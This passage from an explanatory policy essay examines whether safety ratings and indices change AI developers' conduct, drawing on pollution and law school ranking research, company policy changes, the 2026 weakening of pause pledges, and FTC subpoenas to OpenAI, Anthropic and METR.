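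Legislators have used the transparency index more directly. California's governor commissioned the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, and SB 53 drew on the report's recommendations. The report cited the index as evidence that developers disclose too little, and Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, was one of the report's lead writers. The index probably helped shape the law through its authors' expertise and data, and this influence did not depend on any company feeling ashamed of its score.

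### Polluters and law schools

The best evidence that a rating can change a company's conduct comes from a study of pollution. In the early 2000s, KLD, an agency that rated companies for "socially responsible" investors, extended its environmental ratings to many more American companies. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, treated this expansion as close to an experiment because the newly rated companies hadn't asked for a rating. They compared the toxic emissions of several hundred companies over time and found that those with a poor first rating improved more than companies with better ratings or none. The response was stronger where improvement cost less or the company expected to benefit more from it.

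Sharkey and Bromley (2015) studied the same agency, KLD, by tracking the pounds of toxic chemicals released each year by companies it began rating between 2001 and 2004 and by companies it did not rate. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, companies cleaned up after KLD rated them, whatever rating they got. This doesn't quite fit the theory that companies improve out of shame. Perhaps a company takes more care when it knows someone is watching, even if its first rating is good.

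By contrast, *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, which found that companies with favourable ratings later performed worse. If this applied to AI, the developers with the highest ratings would be the ones at risk of getting worse.

Law schools show what happens when a rating matters a great deal. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed more than a hundred administrators and professors about the *U.S. News* rankings of American law schools. Applicants used the rankings, so a school that fell could expect weaker applicants the next year, which might push it down again. Some schools responded by putting more money into helping graduates find work. Others moved students with low test scores into part-time courses,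 which the ranking didn't count, or temporarily hired their own unemployed graduates so they would count as employed. Some spent heavily on brochures for the academics and lawyers who voted on schools' reputations.

This evidence only partly applies to AI. American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions, so the pollution researchers could use figures the raters don't control to check whether companies had improved. Those figures are imperfect. Fung and colleagues note that some manufacturers switched to unlisted chemicals or merely changed how they estimated their emissions. But AI has no equivalent measure, so if a developer's score rises, the raters can't easily tell whether it became safer or learned to write better documents.

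AI developers also face far less pressure from ratings than law schools do. No developer loses its best customers because it dropped from second to fourth on a safety index. This should lead to less gaming, but also less improvement. The finding about cheap improvements probably does apply to AI developers. It suggests that raters will have the most success getting companies to do things like publish a policy or name an executive in charge of risk, and the least success with anything that slows a company down.

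### What AI companies have changed

A company that changes a policy has little reason to credit a rater, so the lack of credit doesn't prove that ratings had no influence. The evidence linking known changes to a rating is much stronger for some changes than for others.

The link between raters' work and developers' behavior is clearest where a rater asked for a change or helped make it, and in two such cases no bad score was needed. Developers disclosed new information for the 2024 transparency index because its team asked them to, and G42 wrote its safety framework with help from SaferAI.

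Some other changes followed a rater's advice. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute told Meta to answer its survey, and Meta answered the next one. The advice was probably the cause, since nobody else was asking Meta to complete the survey. Meta's answers gave the public a little new information, mainly a description of a whistleblowing policy that Meta still doesn't publish in full.

The institute advised Anthropic in July 2025 to publish its whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic has since done so, but it is harder to tell whether the advice was the reason. SB 53 became law that September and requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, so Anthropic had to deal with the subject anyway. OpenAI had published its own policy earlier, after press reports about the restrictive agreements it had made departing staff sign, so journalists deserve more of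 the credit for that.

Dates can also show that criticism didn't cause a change. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI promised to clarify its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project complained about the model after that, so its complaint can't explain the promise. Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a less clear case, because the company had said a report was coming, but criticism may have sped up its release.

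Mistral disputed its failing grade, telling Axios that the AI Safety Index penalises developers that release their models' weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. This is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework, since a company that releases weights can still write one. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a framework, and the Future of Life Institute has again asked it to do so.

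### The retreat from pause pledges

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. This is the strongest evidence against the view that ratings influence developers.

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Its promise to delay now depends on what competitors do, and in a close race with a careless rival it only has to "strongly consider" a delay.

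OpenAI has retreated more gradually. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed further development of a model only if its risk was High or lower with safeguards in place. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI only has to specify adequate safeguards before it continues developing a Critical model, and it can have grounds to relax its own safeguards if a competitor is careless.

Anthropic's reason was competition. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument, and raters can't answer it with a grade, because a company that believes it is in a race for the most important technology in history won't give up its place to get a better one.

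The index didn't offer even that much of an incentive. Anthropic's overall score was 2.67 before it dropped the pledge and 2.66 afterwards, and its grade for safety frameworks went up. Reviewers complained that the industry was moving the goalposts, but a company that looked only at its grades would have seen no penalty for abandoning its best-known promise. Anthropic's SaferAI score would hardly have changed either. In terms of the action cycle, the new information had almost no effect on the overall score, which is the number most people read.

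The retreat is weaker evidence against ratings than it appears, partly because the grading hadn't gone on for long. The transparency index dates from 2023 but doesn't assess whether a company has promised to pause. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, the Future of Life Institute had published only one edition of its index. And nobody knows what the companies would have done without raters. They might have dropped the pledges sooner, or without explanation.

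Anthropic's retreat was already public when the index covered it. Anthropic had published the new policy itself and explained it at length, and Semafor had covered the change months earlier. Defenders of the ratings could still say that they made the retreat visible, but in Anthropic's case this gives the raters too much credit. The index added a comparison, which showed readers who might have attributed Anthropic's decision to one company's troubles that four leading developers had moved in the same direction. Axios and eWeek both reported this.

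This kind of publicity can also exaggerate what companies' policies allow. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said in the institute's announcement that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That goes further than OpenAI's policy, which allows weaker safeguards only if they add no meaningful risk overall. A company may decide that critics who describe its policy this way aren't worth talking to.

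The institute has asked Anthropic to reverse the change and Google DeepMind to reverse its own "backsliding". It lists both requests among ways for companies to improve their scores "with relatively modest effort", though promising to stop while rivals continue may be the most demanding thing a rater could ask for. Anthropic's rule still depends on what its competitors do.

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models in the months after the index came out, but gave reasons other than the index. In September, for example, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in safety tests, Walker reports. The test results seem to have prompted OpenAI to act, which a C from a panel of professors had not done.

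### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The FTC can compel developers to answer. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena that it can ask a federal court to enforce. Each was more than 50 pages long, and the agency sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands.

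The request for both marketing materials and records of safeguards matters because the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it can compare what a company told the public about safety with what its own files contain. METR made a similar comparison for one part of Anthropic's risk report, with Anthropic's permission, but this is not possible for SaferAI or the transparency index.

The table applies Bovens's elements of accountability to the main cases.

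| Case | Must the developer explain itself? | Questions | Judgment | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index | No | 100 indicators, for companies that agree to take part | A score out of 100 | Publicity |
| SaferAI | No | None; it reads the frameworks | A percentage | Publicity |
| AI Safety Index | No | A survey that four of nine companies ignored | Letter grades | Publicity |
| The Midas Project on GPT-5.3-Codex | Not to The Midas Project | Put in public; OpenAI replied through *Fortune* | An alleged breach of SB 53 | Publicity, and a fine only if the state takes up the case |
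| METR at Anthropic | Only by agreement, which Anthropic can end | Access to staff and internal tools | Published reviews, some with heavy redactions | Publicity |
| FTC | Yes, by law | Compulsory documents and testimony | Can formally accuse a company of breaking the law | Lawsuits and binding orders |

The companies hand their documents to the FTC, and the public may see little of them unless a case goes to court. A rater can't compel companies to answer its questions, but it usually publishes the answers it gets.

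It is unclear whether any watchdog helped prompt the inquiry. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the probe to the summer, and Walker reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. The intrusion therefore can't have prompted the probe, though it and later incidents evidently shaped what the FTC asked for in October. The Midas Project's allegation was some months old when the probe began, and the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index came out around the same time. The timing means they could have influenced the FTC, but it gives no reason to think they did, and neither Walker nor Curi names a watchdog's work as a cause. EPIC's comments reached the agency too late to have prompted the inquiry and concerned a separate matter.

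The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also an unlikely ally for groups that warn of catastrophe. He has accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. In July, according to EPIC, the agency suggested that a company might deceive consumers by complying with state AI laws. EPIC replied that a company was more likely to deceive them by breaking those laws. A watchdog that wants to use SB 53 against a developer would probably have more success in California than in Washington.

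The FTC is investigating METR as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). A person familiar with the inquiry told Curi that the agency would send demands to outside AI organisations later. METR has read Anthropic's internal risk reports and has staff working with the company's internal tools, so it may hold information that the FTC wants. The agency could then learn things that Anthropic kept out of METR's public reviews. The investigation could also make developers more reluctant to give evaluators access, if the government may obtain whatever evaluators see.
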